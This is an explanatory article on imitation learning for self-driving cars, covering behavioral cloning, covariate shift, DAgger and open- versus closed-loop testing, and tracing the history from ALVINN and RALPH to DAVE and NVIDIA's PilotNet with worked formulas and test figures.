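# Imitation learning in autonomous driving, from ALVINN to end-to-end systems

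## How a car can learn to drive from human drivers

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a skill by copying recorded examples of someone performing it. In autonomous driving, the examples come from ordinary drives. Engineers fit a car with cameras, and sometimes with radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). While a person drives, a computer records the sensor readings and how the driver uses the wheel and pedals. Engineers then train a neural network on these records until its outputs closely match the driver's actions. Researchers call the trained network a policy, meaning a function that maps what the car senses to what it does, and they call the car it controls the ego vehicle.

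### Rules, rewards and examples

Engineers have two broad ways to specify how a car should drive. One is to write down the desired behavior, either as rules or as a reward, which is a formula that scores each event during a drive and that a training algorithm tries to maximize. The other is to show the car examples of driving.

Driving is hard to write down as a set of rules. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a ball that rolls onto the road. On a residential street, a child may come after it, so the car should slow down. On a highway, sharp braking may cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may be the smaller risk. To cover both cases, the perception engineers must have included balls among the objects the software detects, and the control engineers must have set a different penalty for hitting one on each kind of road.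 Roadworks, accidents ahead and other drivers' mistakes need the same treatment, and the number of such situations has no obvious limit.

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error guided by a reward, which can score outcomes without specifying the maneuvers. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied this method to driving. For nine of them, they could calculate the total reward of two imaginary drives, one in which the car gets halfway to its destination and crashes, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the higher total to the crash.

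For example, suppose a reward gives one point for every 100 meters of progress and subtracts 20 points for a collision. A car that crashes 5 km into a 10 km trip ends with 30 points, and a parked car ends with none. If a collision subtracts 150 points instead, the parked car scores higher than the crashed one, but driving still scores higher on average than staying parked as long as more than half of all trips succeed. Knox and colleagues also calculated this break-even crash rate for the nine rewards. Even under the strictest, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would.

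These were research rewards, one of them for a racing game, and none was about to be used on public roads. A light crash penalty can also be deliberate, because under a heavy one a learning algorithm may settle on never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it as the driving improves. The result shows how far a plausible formula can be from what its designers wanted, though it doesn't prove that no good driving reward exists. Designers have to combine progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on everyone outside the car into a single number. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the right balance also changes with region, weather and type of road.

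When a car learns from examples, engineers don't have to specify how much each risk matters. A driver who slows for a ball on a residential street has already weighed the risk to a child who might follow it against the risk of being hit from behind. However, the recording shows only what the driver did, not why.

Driving is an unusually good test of how far learning from examples can go, because people already produce examples in enormous numbers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that there were 36,640 road deaths in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Those figures imply about 3.3 trillion miles of driving that year. Recording one mile in a million would give 3.3 million miles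 of demonstrations.

Driving failures can be counted as collisions or as moments when a human had to step in, and either count can be divided by the distance driven. Human drivers set a demanding standard of roughly one death per 91 million miles. Ten million miles without a death is therefore very little evidence that a test fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do.

### Behavioral cloning

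The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning: supervised learning that trains a policy to output what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Let *o* stand for an observation, meaning the camera images and other readings at one moment, and *a* for the action the human took at that moment. A dataset *D* is a long list of such pairs. Training searches for the policy

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[\,\ell(\pi(o),a)\,\right]$$

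where π(*o*) is the policy's action, ℓ is the loss (a number that grows as the two actions move apart) and the 𝔼 takes the average over the recorded pairs. In words, training picks the policy whose actions lie closest, on average, to the human's. The formula contains no roads, lanes or pedestrians.

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives a small example of imitation learning in a driving simulator, with the simulator's own autopilot as the main demonstrator. The network sets throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second, and the loss adds up the errors in the three. Steering runs from −1 to 1 and its error is squared, so if the demonstrator steered 0.10 and the network gives 0.13, steering adds 0.0009 to the loss.

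A network's average error can be low even if it fails at rare actions such as braking. In Kieto's 3.3 hours of training data, 89% of the short clips show the car going straight, and the demonstrator touches the brake in only 2%. A network that never braked would match the demonstrator's use of the brake in 98% of the clips.

Many newer systems output a trajectory instead of pedal and wheel positions. A trajectory is the car's planned path over the next few seconds, given as a list of timed positions called waypoints, and a conventional controller steers the car along it. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trajectories have become the usual output in research, partly because engineers can check whether a planned path leads to a collision or off the road before the car follows it.

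The standard yardstick for a trajectory is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and the positions where the human driver actually went:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{p}_k - p_k\rVert$$

Here *K* is the number of waypoints, p̂ₖ is the planned position at waypoint *k*, and pₖ is the recorded position. If a plan misses four recorded positions by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 meters, its ADE is 0.5 meters. Researchers often report the last miss separately as the final displacement error, as *Efficient Baselines for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2023) does. In this example, it is 1.0 meter.

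A recorded drive shows only one of the acceptable ways to drive. At a gap in oncoming traffic, one careful driver goes and another waits, so a plan to wait is penalized if the recorded driver went. Training on squared distances can make this problem dangerous. If half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared distance to theirs goes straight into it. When researchers predict the movements of other road users, they often let the model make several predictions and count only the best one, a practice described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). This doesn't work for a car that has to act, because it must commit to one path.

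### Open loop and closed loop

Displacement error is measured in an open-loop test. Engineers play back a recorded drive and compare the network's output at each moment with the human's. The network's output has no effect on the next image, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car, on a road or in a simulator, and so determines the next input. Kieto points out that at twenty decisions a second, one minute of driving has 1,200 such steps.

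Open-loop tests are popular because they are cheap, safe and exactly repeatable, but they can be badly misleading. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives, four of the models produced an acceptable plan for 86–95% of the turns. When the same four models drove turns themselves in three photorealistic simulations of real streets, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the passing rule was more lenient. A replay of the human's drive passed 88–100% of the turns, so the simulators can't explain most of the drop.

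The two kinds of test can even disagree. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a variant simply trained for longer on recorded drives had the lowest displacement error of its family but added the most at-fault failures in closed loop. Its overall closed-loop score did not measurably change.

### Covariate shift

The main reason for the gap is covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own errors lead it into. For example, a car traveling at 25 meters per second (56 miles per hour) with its heading off by half a degree drifts sideways by 25 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.22 meters, each second. If nothing corrects it, the car is a meter off its line in under five seconds. A car centered in a typical US highway lane has a little less than a meter on each side, so by then its wheels are on the lane marking.

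When the car has drifted a meter to the side, its camera sees the road off-center and at a slight angle. The human driver corrected such drifts within a few centimeters, so the recordings contain few or no examples of what to do from this position. The network still produces an output, but it is probably worse than usual, and the next image will be even less like the training data. Recording more of the same careful driving helps little because it adds more of the same well-centered views.

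In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state how bad this can get. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert visited. If it stayed in such situations for a drive of *T* steps, it would make about *T*ε mistakes on average. But an early mistake can put the policy somewhere unfamiliar for the rest of the drive, and in the worst case the expected number grows to *T*²ε. For Kieto's one-minute drive and an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected number is 0.12 if the policy stays in familiar situations, and the worst-case bound is 144.

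That bound is a worst case that some problems do reach, but driving is often more forgiving. Where a small error is easy to undo, the damage stays close to the optimistic figure. Gao and colleagues found this on straight roads, where most models steered a drifting car back on course. In one simulator, four of the models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of equally long turns. Junctions left much less room for error. Turning the car by 4° at the entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, though moving it 5 cm sideways did almost nothing. For one model, they also measured the effect of shifting from the human's positions to its own. Its plan strayed more than a meter from the human's path on 2–3% of frames when they started it from the human's positions inside junctions, and on 12% when it drove on from its own positions.

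Kieto, by contrast, reports that his small policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes recovered from large deviations. But it drove with no other traffic, received lane positions directly from the simulator's map, and was trained on drives that began slightly off-center. He describes the closed-loop results as observed rather than measured.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy drives, and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches. Engineers add these examples to the original demonstrations, retrain the policy and repeat, so the training data come to include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

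Gao and colleagues applied a version of this to an open-source lane-keeping model that was not designed for junctions. It passed 19% of turns at first, 51% after further training on recorded drives, and 76% after closed-loop training with corrections. When they left out the examples labeled from the policy's own states, the pass rate dropped by 9 to 15 points across the three simulators, so the corrections account for only part of the gain. The method is expensive with human experts, and Tampuu and colleagues note that a policy can fail in an unlimited number of ways.

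### Modular pipelines and the two senses of "end-to-end"

Engineers who use behavioral cloning must still decide how much of the car's software the network should replace. The conventional design is a modular pipeline, a chain of separately built stages connected by hand-designed interfaces. Perception finds the lanes and other road users, prediction estimates where those users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. The car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race, had software divided into about thirty modules. In a modular pipeline, engineers can trace a driving error to a particular stage, and different teams can improve each one.

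A driving system split into separate stages can lose information between them. The perception stage typically passes on a list of boxes marking the objects it has detected, and the later stages can't use anything the boxes leave out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network that works from the image could use the reflection, but a planner that receives only boxes can't. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that errors also accumulate from one stage to the next.

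"End-to-end" is the usual name for the alternative, and it has two senses. In the narrow sense, a single network turns sensor readings into driving commands, with nothing readable in between. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still uses the term this way. In the broad sense, which Guan and colleagues prefer, engineers train a system's stages jointly on the driving output, and the system may well contain a map of the lanes or a list of detected objects. From here on, "end-to-end" has the broad sense. The difference matters in arguments about safety, because the complaint that nobody can see why an end-to-end system did something applies much more to the narrow kind.

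Neither sense of "end-to-end" implies that a system learns by imitation. Engineers can train the planning stage of a modular pipeline by behavioral cloning, and an end-to-end network by reinforcement learning.

### Who is driving

How to interpret a driving record depends on the car's level of automation. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and must be ready to act at any moment. The plain-language test in *Driving Automation Definitions* is "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the system performs the complete driving task from Level 3 upward. At Level 4 it does so within set limits, such as one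 part of a city, and must reach a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, so the car can travel with nobody at the wheel.

The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how skilled the system is. A Level 2 system may work on far more roads than a Level 4 one. A mistake that could end in a crash or a car stopped in the road at Level 4 usually ends in a takeover at Level 2, with the human taking back control, so the number of takeovers depends on the human as well as the software. Knox and colleagues point out that, in the test mileage companies report in California, a safety driver who steps in early lowers the miles per disengagement (the state's term for a takeover or shutdown of the system) and may raise the miles per collision.

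## ALVINN and the Carnegie Mellon vans, 1988–1995

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began training neural networks to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevy van with onboard computers, a video camera and a laser range finder. He called the system ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. It chose only the steering direction, and its first version did not copy a human driver.

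### A network that learned from artificial roads

The first version, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* (1988), had three layers of units, each unit holding a number called its activation. In the input layer, a grid of 30 × 32 units held the blue channel of a coarse video image, because blue gave the strongest contrast between the road and its surroundings. A second grid, of 8 × 32 units, held range-finder readings, with higher values for nearer objects. The last input unit indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image.

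These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units that represented directions of travel, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right one. A 46th output gave the road's relative brightness in the current image, and the computer passed it back as an input for the next image.

Pomerleau thought it impractical to collect enough real images, partly because any change in the camera's angle would mean starting again. Instead, he used a program to draw 1,200 artificial road images with realistic noise, varying the road's position and the lighting. The target for each image was the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 meters ahead. This turn could be calculated geometrically, so no human driver had to supply it.

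After 40 passes through the training images, the network came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial images. It then steered the Navlab at half a meter per second, slower than walking pace, along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus in sunny fall weather. Another Carnegie Mellon group's image-processing program drove the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, though on a faster computer. The network's advantage was development time. Pomerleau reports that half an hour of training matched performance that had taken the university's vision groups many months of programming and tuning, though that half hour excludes the work of building the road generator.

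He also examined the connections of individual hidden units to see what each responded to. When all the artificial roads had the same width, a typical unit learned to respond to a whole road in one, two or three particular positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit learned to respond to just one edge of the road. One edge doesn't determine the steering direction when the road's width is unknown, so each of these units supported a broad range of directions. Units for the left and right edges combined to give the direction.

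The 1988 paper also describes a problem with the brightness input, which indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. This rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could get its brightness output right by copying the input without using the picture. To prevent this, Pomerleau set the input to random values early in training and supplied the true value only once the network could work out the brightness from the image. A related fault, in which a network relies on an input that predicts the driver's action without causing it, became known as causal confusion about thirty years later.

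ALVINN also had trouble at forks in the road. Its output could have two widely separated peaks, one for each branch, and the steering often swung back and forth between them. Both directions were acceptable, and nothing in the input showed which one to take. From 2017, researchers addressed this problem by also giving their networks a turn command.

### The output code

A network trained on artificial road images reached 1.8 meters per second on the campus path, in snow and rain as well as sunshine, but drawing the images took about six hours of computing time. If the artificial roads curved less than the real one, the network failed at sharp bends. Highways with several lanes would have needed a far more complicated drawing program. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the solution to these problems, which was to train on real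 images while a person drove.

The new network was much smaller, with 960 video inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 direction units, which cut the number of connections from about 36,600 to 4,950. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains that the video image alone was enough for following a road. The 1988 tests had already suggested this, since feeding the network a constant, obstacle-free range image had made no noticeable difference to its driving.

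Training did not push the network to activate one output unit and leave the rest at zero. Instead, the target was a smooth hill of activation centered on the correct steering direction:

$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the target activation of output unit *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the distance, in units, between that unit and the correct direction. If the correct direction lies halfway between units 15 and 16, both are half a unit away and have a target of 0.98. The targets for the next four units on either side are 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13.

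To steer, the computer finds the most active output unit and takes the center of mass of the hill around it, meaning the average of the unit numbers weighted by their actual activations *y*ᵢ:

$$\text{direction} = \frac{\sum_i i\,y_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

If the network reproduces the targets in the example, the result is 15.5, a direction between units 15 and 16. The 1988 version used only the most active unit, so it would have had to output 15 or 16. The hill also makes the task easier to learn, because a slight shift of the road in the image changes the target only slightly. With a code that has one active unit, the same shift could require that unit to switch off and its neighbor to switch on.

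### Training "on the fly"

Pomerleau called the new method training "on the fly". While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the computer repeated this cycle:

1. It captured a camera image, reduced it to 30 × 32 pixels and paired it with the direction in which the person was steering.
2. It shifted the image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 meters, which gave 15 versions including the original. The shifted versions showed the road as if the van were up to 1.75 meters out of position. The computer corrected the steering label of each one so that it led the van back.
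3. It put these 15 examples into a buffer of 200, in place of the 10 old examples on which the network made the smallest errors and 5 others picked at random.
4. It ran all 200 examples through the network once and adjusted the connections to reduce the errors.

Training required about 50 cycles, which took roughly five minutes. In that time the van covered about a third of a mile, and the network learned from some 50 camera images, which shifting had turned into 750 examples. The network could then steer on parts of the road it had never encountered. It processed 25 images per second and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the Navlab's top speed.

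The shifted images counter covariate shift by supplying the examples of recovery that a good driver never provides. Pomerleau first considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose, but rejected this for two reasons he gives in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*. The network would learn to swerve off the road as well as back onto it, unless someone switched off learning during the first half of each swerve. Swerving often enough to cover many situations would also take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

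Software could shift the picture, but the driver had never been in the shifted position, so someone had to decide what the correct steering would have been. Pomerleau assumed that the van should head for the point the driver was already steering toward, a fixed distance ahead. The turn that gets it there has radius

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

where *l* is the distance to look ahead and *d* is how far to the side of that point the van would end up if it went straight on. For example, take a driver who is going straight at 8 meters per second, and look ahead 2.5 seconds, or 20 meters. For an image shifted by half a meter, *d* is 0.5 and the radius is about 400 meters, a gentle curve back to the middle.

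Pomerleau compared the formula with an earlier study of human drivers. At 50 kilometers per hour, people who were a meter out of position steered back along curves with radii between 511 and 1,194 meters, and his formula gave a radius of 594 meters. The training examples for recovery came from a small hand-written model of driving, but it roughly matched what people do.

The buffer is needed because most driving is monotonous. After a long straight stretch, a network trained only on the latest images would lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead. Discarding the examples with the smallest errors keeps those on which the network still performs poorly. However, when an inattentive driver steers wrongly, the network's error on that example stays large because the example itself is wrong. The five random replacements eventually remove such examples. Pomerleau later adopted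 a simpler rule, which chose the replacement that would bring the buffer's average steering direction closest to straight ahead. This rule relies on another fact supplied by hand, that left and right turns are equally common in the long run.

Pomerleau tested the two devices by training three networks on a 150-meter stretch of bicycle path that ended in a long right turn. Each network then steered the van along a different 100-meter stretch at 4 miles per hour. The network trained only on live images soon drove off the right side of the path. The one also trained on transformed images stayed on the path but averaged 29 centimeters right of center, with a standard deviation of 63 centimeters. The third, which used both transformed images and the buffer, averaged 3 centimeters right of center, with a standard deviation of 15.

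In a separate test, when fewer leaves covered the path, the full method had a standard deviation of 7.2 centimeters, compared with 5.5 for a human driver. All the tests took place on one short, quiet path. Still, they were closed-loop, and the three networks had trained on the same number of images, so the differences between the networks came from which images each had trained on.

### False cues

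Because ALVINN's networks learned their own features, the same method worked on many kinds of road. The hidden units learned to detect painted lines on multi-lane roads, and road edges and road-shaped areas of even brightness on single-lane roads. But a network could also learn to rely on the wrong feature. Pomerleau trained one on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in the direction it was trained on, but swerved from side to side in the other direction because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

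Shifting the camera's viewpoint sideways in software created a false cue of its own. The shifted image should include a strip of ground that the real camera never saw, so the program has to fill it in. In Pomerleau's first method, the program copied the nearest visible point, which smeared lane lines sideways. The length of the smears correlated with the corrected steering label, so the network learned to steer by them and drove poorly on real images, which have none. He then had the program extend lines and edges parallel to the van's original heading, which cut the average steering error on 100 real test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

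Pomerleau advised training on data varied enough to make such accidental cues unreliable. That helps when engineers can guess what needs to vary. The network's reliance on the ditch was easy to diagnose because its five hidden units were few enough to inspect.

### Highway speeds and Dickmanns's cars

The Navlab's drive system, not the network, set the limit of 20 miles per hour, and Carnegie Mellon was already building a faster vehicle. Pomerleau later reported that after about four minutes of training, ALVINN drove at up to 55 miles per hour and as far as 22 miles without intervention. Other ALVINN networks used laser images to follow roads in total darkness.

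Each network learned from human driving to follow one kind of road, since Pomerleau found it more efficient to train several specialists than a single network for everything. He used rules to choose which network should steer at any moment. He trained another network on laser range images to swerve around obstacles, and a written rule let the road-following network steer unless the obstacle network's output was a sharp turn. A map module could favor the two-lane highway network on two-lane highways and decide which way to turn at intersections. For lane changes, *Vision Guided Lane Transition* (Jochem, Pomerleau and Thorpe, 1995) describes either switching between two trained networks or using software to move a virtual camera toward the next lane.

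Lane following was not always reliable either. Time's *On the Road with ALVINN* describes a run at 88 kilometers per hour (55 mph) on a divided highway in Pennsylvania. The Humvee lurched to the right across both lanes, then to the left onto the gravel shoulder and nearly into a ditch, before graduate student Todd Jochem took the wheel.

In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns had taken a different approach to highway driving. According to Dickmanns (2002), American groups concentrated on special computer and software architectures for vision, partly inspired by biology, while the German work grew out of control engineering and used ordinary microprocessors. His system tracked features that programmers had chosen, such as painted lane lines, and Pomerleau credited it with 60 miles per hour on the autobahn when ALVINN had reached only 20. Pomerleau argued that Dickmanns had given up generality for this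 speed, because a programmer would have to choose new features and write new detectors for a dirt road or a bicycle path. ALVINN could learn to drive on either from a few minutes of human driving there.

### RALPH and the 1995 drive across America

In July 1995 Pomerleau and Jochem crossed the United States in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan, on a trip they called No Hands Across America. A program called RALPH, the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler, steered the van, according to Pomerleau and Jochem's *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (1996). Popular accounts often mistakenly credit ALVINN. *The Neural Network That Drove Across America* (1995), for instance, describes a van steered by a neural network and equipped with ALVINN. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* (2023).

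In Jalopnik's *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995*, Jochem writes that by late 1994 Pomerleau had taken ALVINN about as far as it could go. Pomerleau thought its training speed and performance would keep it from driving very well on all road types in all weather and light. During a drive through a Rocky Mountain snowstorm, he had an idea that led him to abandon ALVINN at once and build RALPH between January and about May 1995. Jochem doesn't reveal the idea, which he calls proprietary, and he claims only that RALPH quickly equaled ALVINN on local roads.

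RALPH splits steering into three steps (Pomerleau, *RALPH*, 1995): it samples the camera image, determines how sharply the road curves, and determines how far the vehicle is from the center of the lane. It then combines the curvature and the offset into a steering command. A person had chosen these two quantities in advance, whereas ALVINN learned what mattered from its training data. RALPH could still use many kinds of visual evidence, including lane markings, road edges, ruts, discolored pavement and even the position of the car ahead (Carnegie Mellon University, *Look, Ma, No Hands*, 2015).

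RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The researchers had to take the wheel on some newly paved roads without markings, and sometimes because of shadows or a low sun. The program could also compare its steering command with the driver's and warn when the vehicle was leaving the road. Pomerleau and Jochem founded a company to sell that version for commercial vehicles.

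That November, Dickmanns's group sent its car, VaMP, from Munich to Odense in Denmark. VaMP controlled both steering and speed by vision for more than 1,600 kilometers, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's own site. It reached 180 kilometers per hour on an open stretch of autobahn, and its longest run without interruption was about 160 kilometers. It made more than 400 lane changes, but a safety driver had to start each one because the car had no rear view. At top speed, the safety driver also had to spot distant obstacles.

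## Convolutional steering networks from DAVE to PilotNet, 2003–2020

Eight years after Pomerleau dropped ALVINN in favor of RALPH, the US defense research agency DARPA funded a project to test whether a neural network could learn to drive off-road by copying a person. It ran from September 2003 to June 2004, according to an NYU project page. The team consisted of engineers from Net-Scale Technologies, a New Jersey company, and Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who had pioneered convolutional neural networks for reading handwritten digits. Their vehicle, DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), was a radio-controlled truck about 50 centimeters long with two small cameras behind a plastic windshield. It had to cross unfamiliar backyards, parks and construction sites without hitting anything.

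### DAVE and the case against a second frame

For *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues collected demonstrations from an operator who watched the picture from one camera through video goggles and steered with a joystick. He had to drive straight until an obstacle came close, then steer around it, always starting the turn at about the same distance. Without such rules, similar images would have been paired with conflicting steering commands. The team collected about 1,500 clips on 17 days and used 95,000 pairs of left and right images for training and 32,000, from other clips, for testing. They kept the roughly one frame in twenty that radio interference had spoiled.

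ALVINN's network was fully connected, with a separate weight for each link between an input and a hidden unit. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect an edge wherever the edge appears. DAVE's network took in 51,852 numbers per image pair. A single fully connected hidden unit would have needed that many weights, while the entire first layer of DAVE's network had 276. Its six layers together had 3.15 million connections but only about 72,000 adjustable parameters. The network's two outputs represented "left" and "right".

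On the test images, the network's steering class (left, straight or right) differed from the operator's 35.8% of the time. LeCun and colleagues give good reasons why this figure overstated the danger. The operator may have passed a tree on the left where the network chose the right, or the network may have begun the same turn a moment earlier. After comparing the two steering signals over 8,000 test frames, they judged that the network would have failed to avoid only a few obstacles.

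The network based each decision on a single moment in time. According to Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the team had planned to supply two consecutive frames so that the network could also use motion. But two frames reveal how sharply the truck is already turning, and because an operator's steering changes slowly, the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle very well. Training would have favored a network that simply repeated the current turn, and LeCun and colleagues expected such a robot to turn in circles. They rejected the idea on this reasoning and report no experiment with it, but later studies of driving networks tested the effect of adding past frames.

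The team also trained the network on its own driving, several years before Ross and colleagues published DAgger. In January 2004 the network drove while a person stood by to correct it, which produced another 24,000 frames. A network trained on these frames drove straight ahead and almost never tried to avoid an obstacle. The team attributed this to the person mostly letting the network run, which made corrections rare in the data. When they gave significant weight only to the moments of correction, the network drove better, but still worse than the one trained on the operator's drives. The new data set was small and full of radio faults, so the experiment is weak evidence about the method in general.

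In complex terrain, DAVE averaged about 20 meters between crashes, or roughly ten seconds at its usual speed, and it tended to drive toward the sun when the sun was low. The project nevertheless helped persuade DARPA to start a larger program on learning for ground robots in December 2004.

### How NVIDIA trained PilotNet

In February 2015 two of DAVE's engineers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined the chip maker NVIDIA to try the idea on full-size cars. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) presented the result as DAVE-2, which NVIDIA later renamed PilotNet.

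Three cameras behind the windshield recorded the road while a person drove, and the car's internal data network supplied the steering data. The label for each image was 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn in meters. A right-hand curve with a radius of 200 meters gives 0.005, the same curve to the left gives −0.005, and a straight road gives zero. If the label were *r* itself, a change from a barely perceptible right turn to a barely perceptible left one could move it from 10,000 to −10,000, while 1/*r* would change by only 0.0002.

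By March 28, 2016, the team had collected about 72 hours of driving data, most of it from central New Jersey, in clear and bad weather, by day and night, and on roads from highways to unpaved tracks. They kept only the parts in which the driver stayed in a lane, sampled them at ten frames per second, and raised the share of curves so that the network would not be biased toward driving straight.

They also needed pictures of a car out of position, as Pomerleau had. The left and right cameras supplied two such views. For other positions, software transformed the nearest camera's image on the assumption that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. On flat ground, if the camera is *h* meters above the road and moves sideways by *s* meters, a point *y* pixels below the horizon moves across the picture by

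$$\Delta x = \frac{s\,y}{h}$$

pixels. With the camera 1.5 meters up and a shift of half a meter, a patch of road 60 pixels below the horizon moves by 20 pixels, and one 15 pixels below it moves by 5. That is correct for the road surface but wrong for a utility pole. The whole pole is at one distance, so in a real photograph it would all move by 20 pixels. The software moves its base by 20 pixels and the part above the horizon not at all, and the pole leans. Bojarski and colleagues reported that such distortions were not a big problem for training. In 2019 the group found otherwise.

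The engineers chose the size of each shift and rotation at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. Each transformed image was labeled with the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading within two seconds. As with ALVINN, these recovery labels came from an engineer's formula rather than from a driver.

The NVIDIA group added simulated rotations to its training data after a failed test. Before it had a car that a computer could steer, the group tested its network on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on an off-road path near the office. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the Husky followed the path for a few tens of meters and then drifted off it. The team suspected that the shifted images in the training data had taught the network to recover from being too far to one side but not from pointing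 the wrong way. It added images with all the pixels moved sideways by the same amount, which imitates a rotation, together with matching steering corrections. The Husky then stayed on the path.

The 2016 network had nine layers: one that normalized the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It had about 27 million connections and 250,000 parameters, and its only output was 1/*r*. The engineers thought of the convolutional layers as finding features and the fully connected layers as the controller, but they acknowledged that the two roles could not be cleanly separated because training adjusted all the layers together.

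### The replay simulator and the autonomy score

Before each road test, the engineers tested the network on recorded drives in closed loop. Their simulator gave the network the first frame and passed the network's steering command to a mathematical model of the car, which calculated the car's position at the next frame. The simulator then altered the next recorded frame, by the same flat-ground method, to show the view from that position, and repeated the cycle. This is a form of log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does.

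People had marked the center of the lane in every frame. When the simulated car strayed more than a meter from it, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds, long enough for a person to take the wheel, recenter the car and switch the system on again. For *n* interventions in a test of *t* seconds, the score was

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{6n}{t}\right)\times 100$$

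Ten six-second interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%, and a score of 98% means one every 300 seconds. The recorded test routes covered about 100 miles in three hours. At that average speed, a car scoring 98% would go about 2.8 miles between interventions, and a person would have to intervene 36 times over the whole test.

In road tests, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to nearby Atlantic Highlands. It also covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention. These figures exclude lane changes and turns from one road to another, which the network was not trained to make. The car's adaptive cruise control, not the network, handled speed.

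In *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions*, the Finnish group of Maanpää, Taher and colleagues (2020) tested a close copy of the network under harder conditions. They trained it on about 28 hours of their own driving, half of it in winter. On 9.5 kilometers of narrow, winding asphalt with unclear lane markings, it steered 92.7% of the time but needed 21 takeovers, or one every 450 meters. On 4.1 kilometers of gravel, it steered 98.9% of the time with three takeovers. The gravel drive took about ten minutes, so at six seconds per takeover the score would have been about 97%. The percentage therefore depends on how quickly the driver gives control back, and it can be high even when the car needs help every few minutes.

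Maanpää and colleagues also tried lidar scans as input. The lidar network's steering error on recorded drives was slightly larger than the camera network's, 7.33° against 7.18°, but it needed only 14 takeovers on the asphalt road. A network that combined both sensors had the smallest recorded error, 6.00°, but needed 20 takeovers. The ranking is uncertain because the sun moved between runs and each network drove the road only once. The low sun overexposed the wet road in the camera image, which is a plausible reason for the lidar network's advantage.

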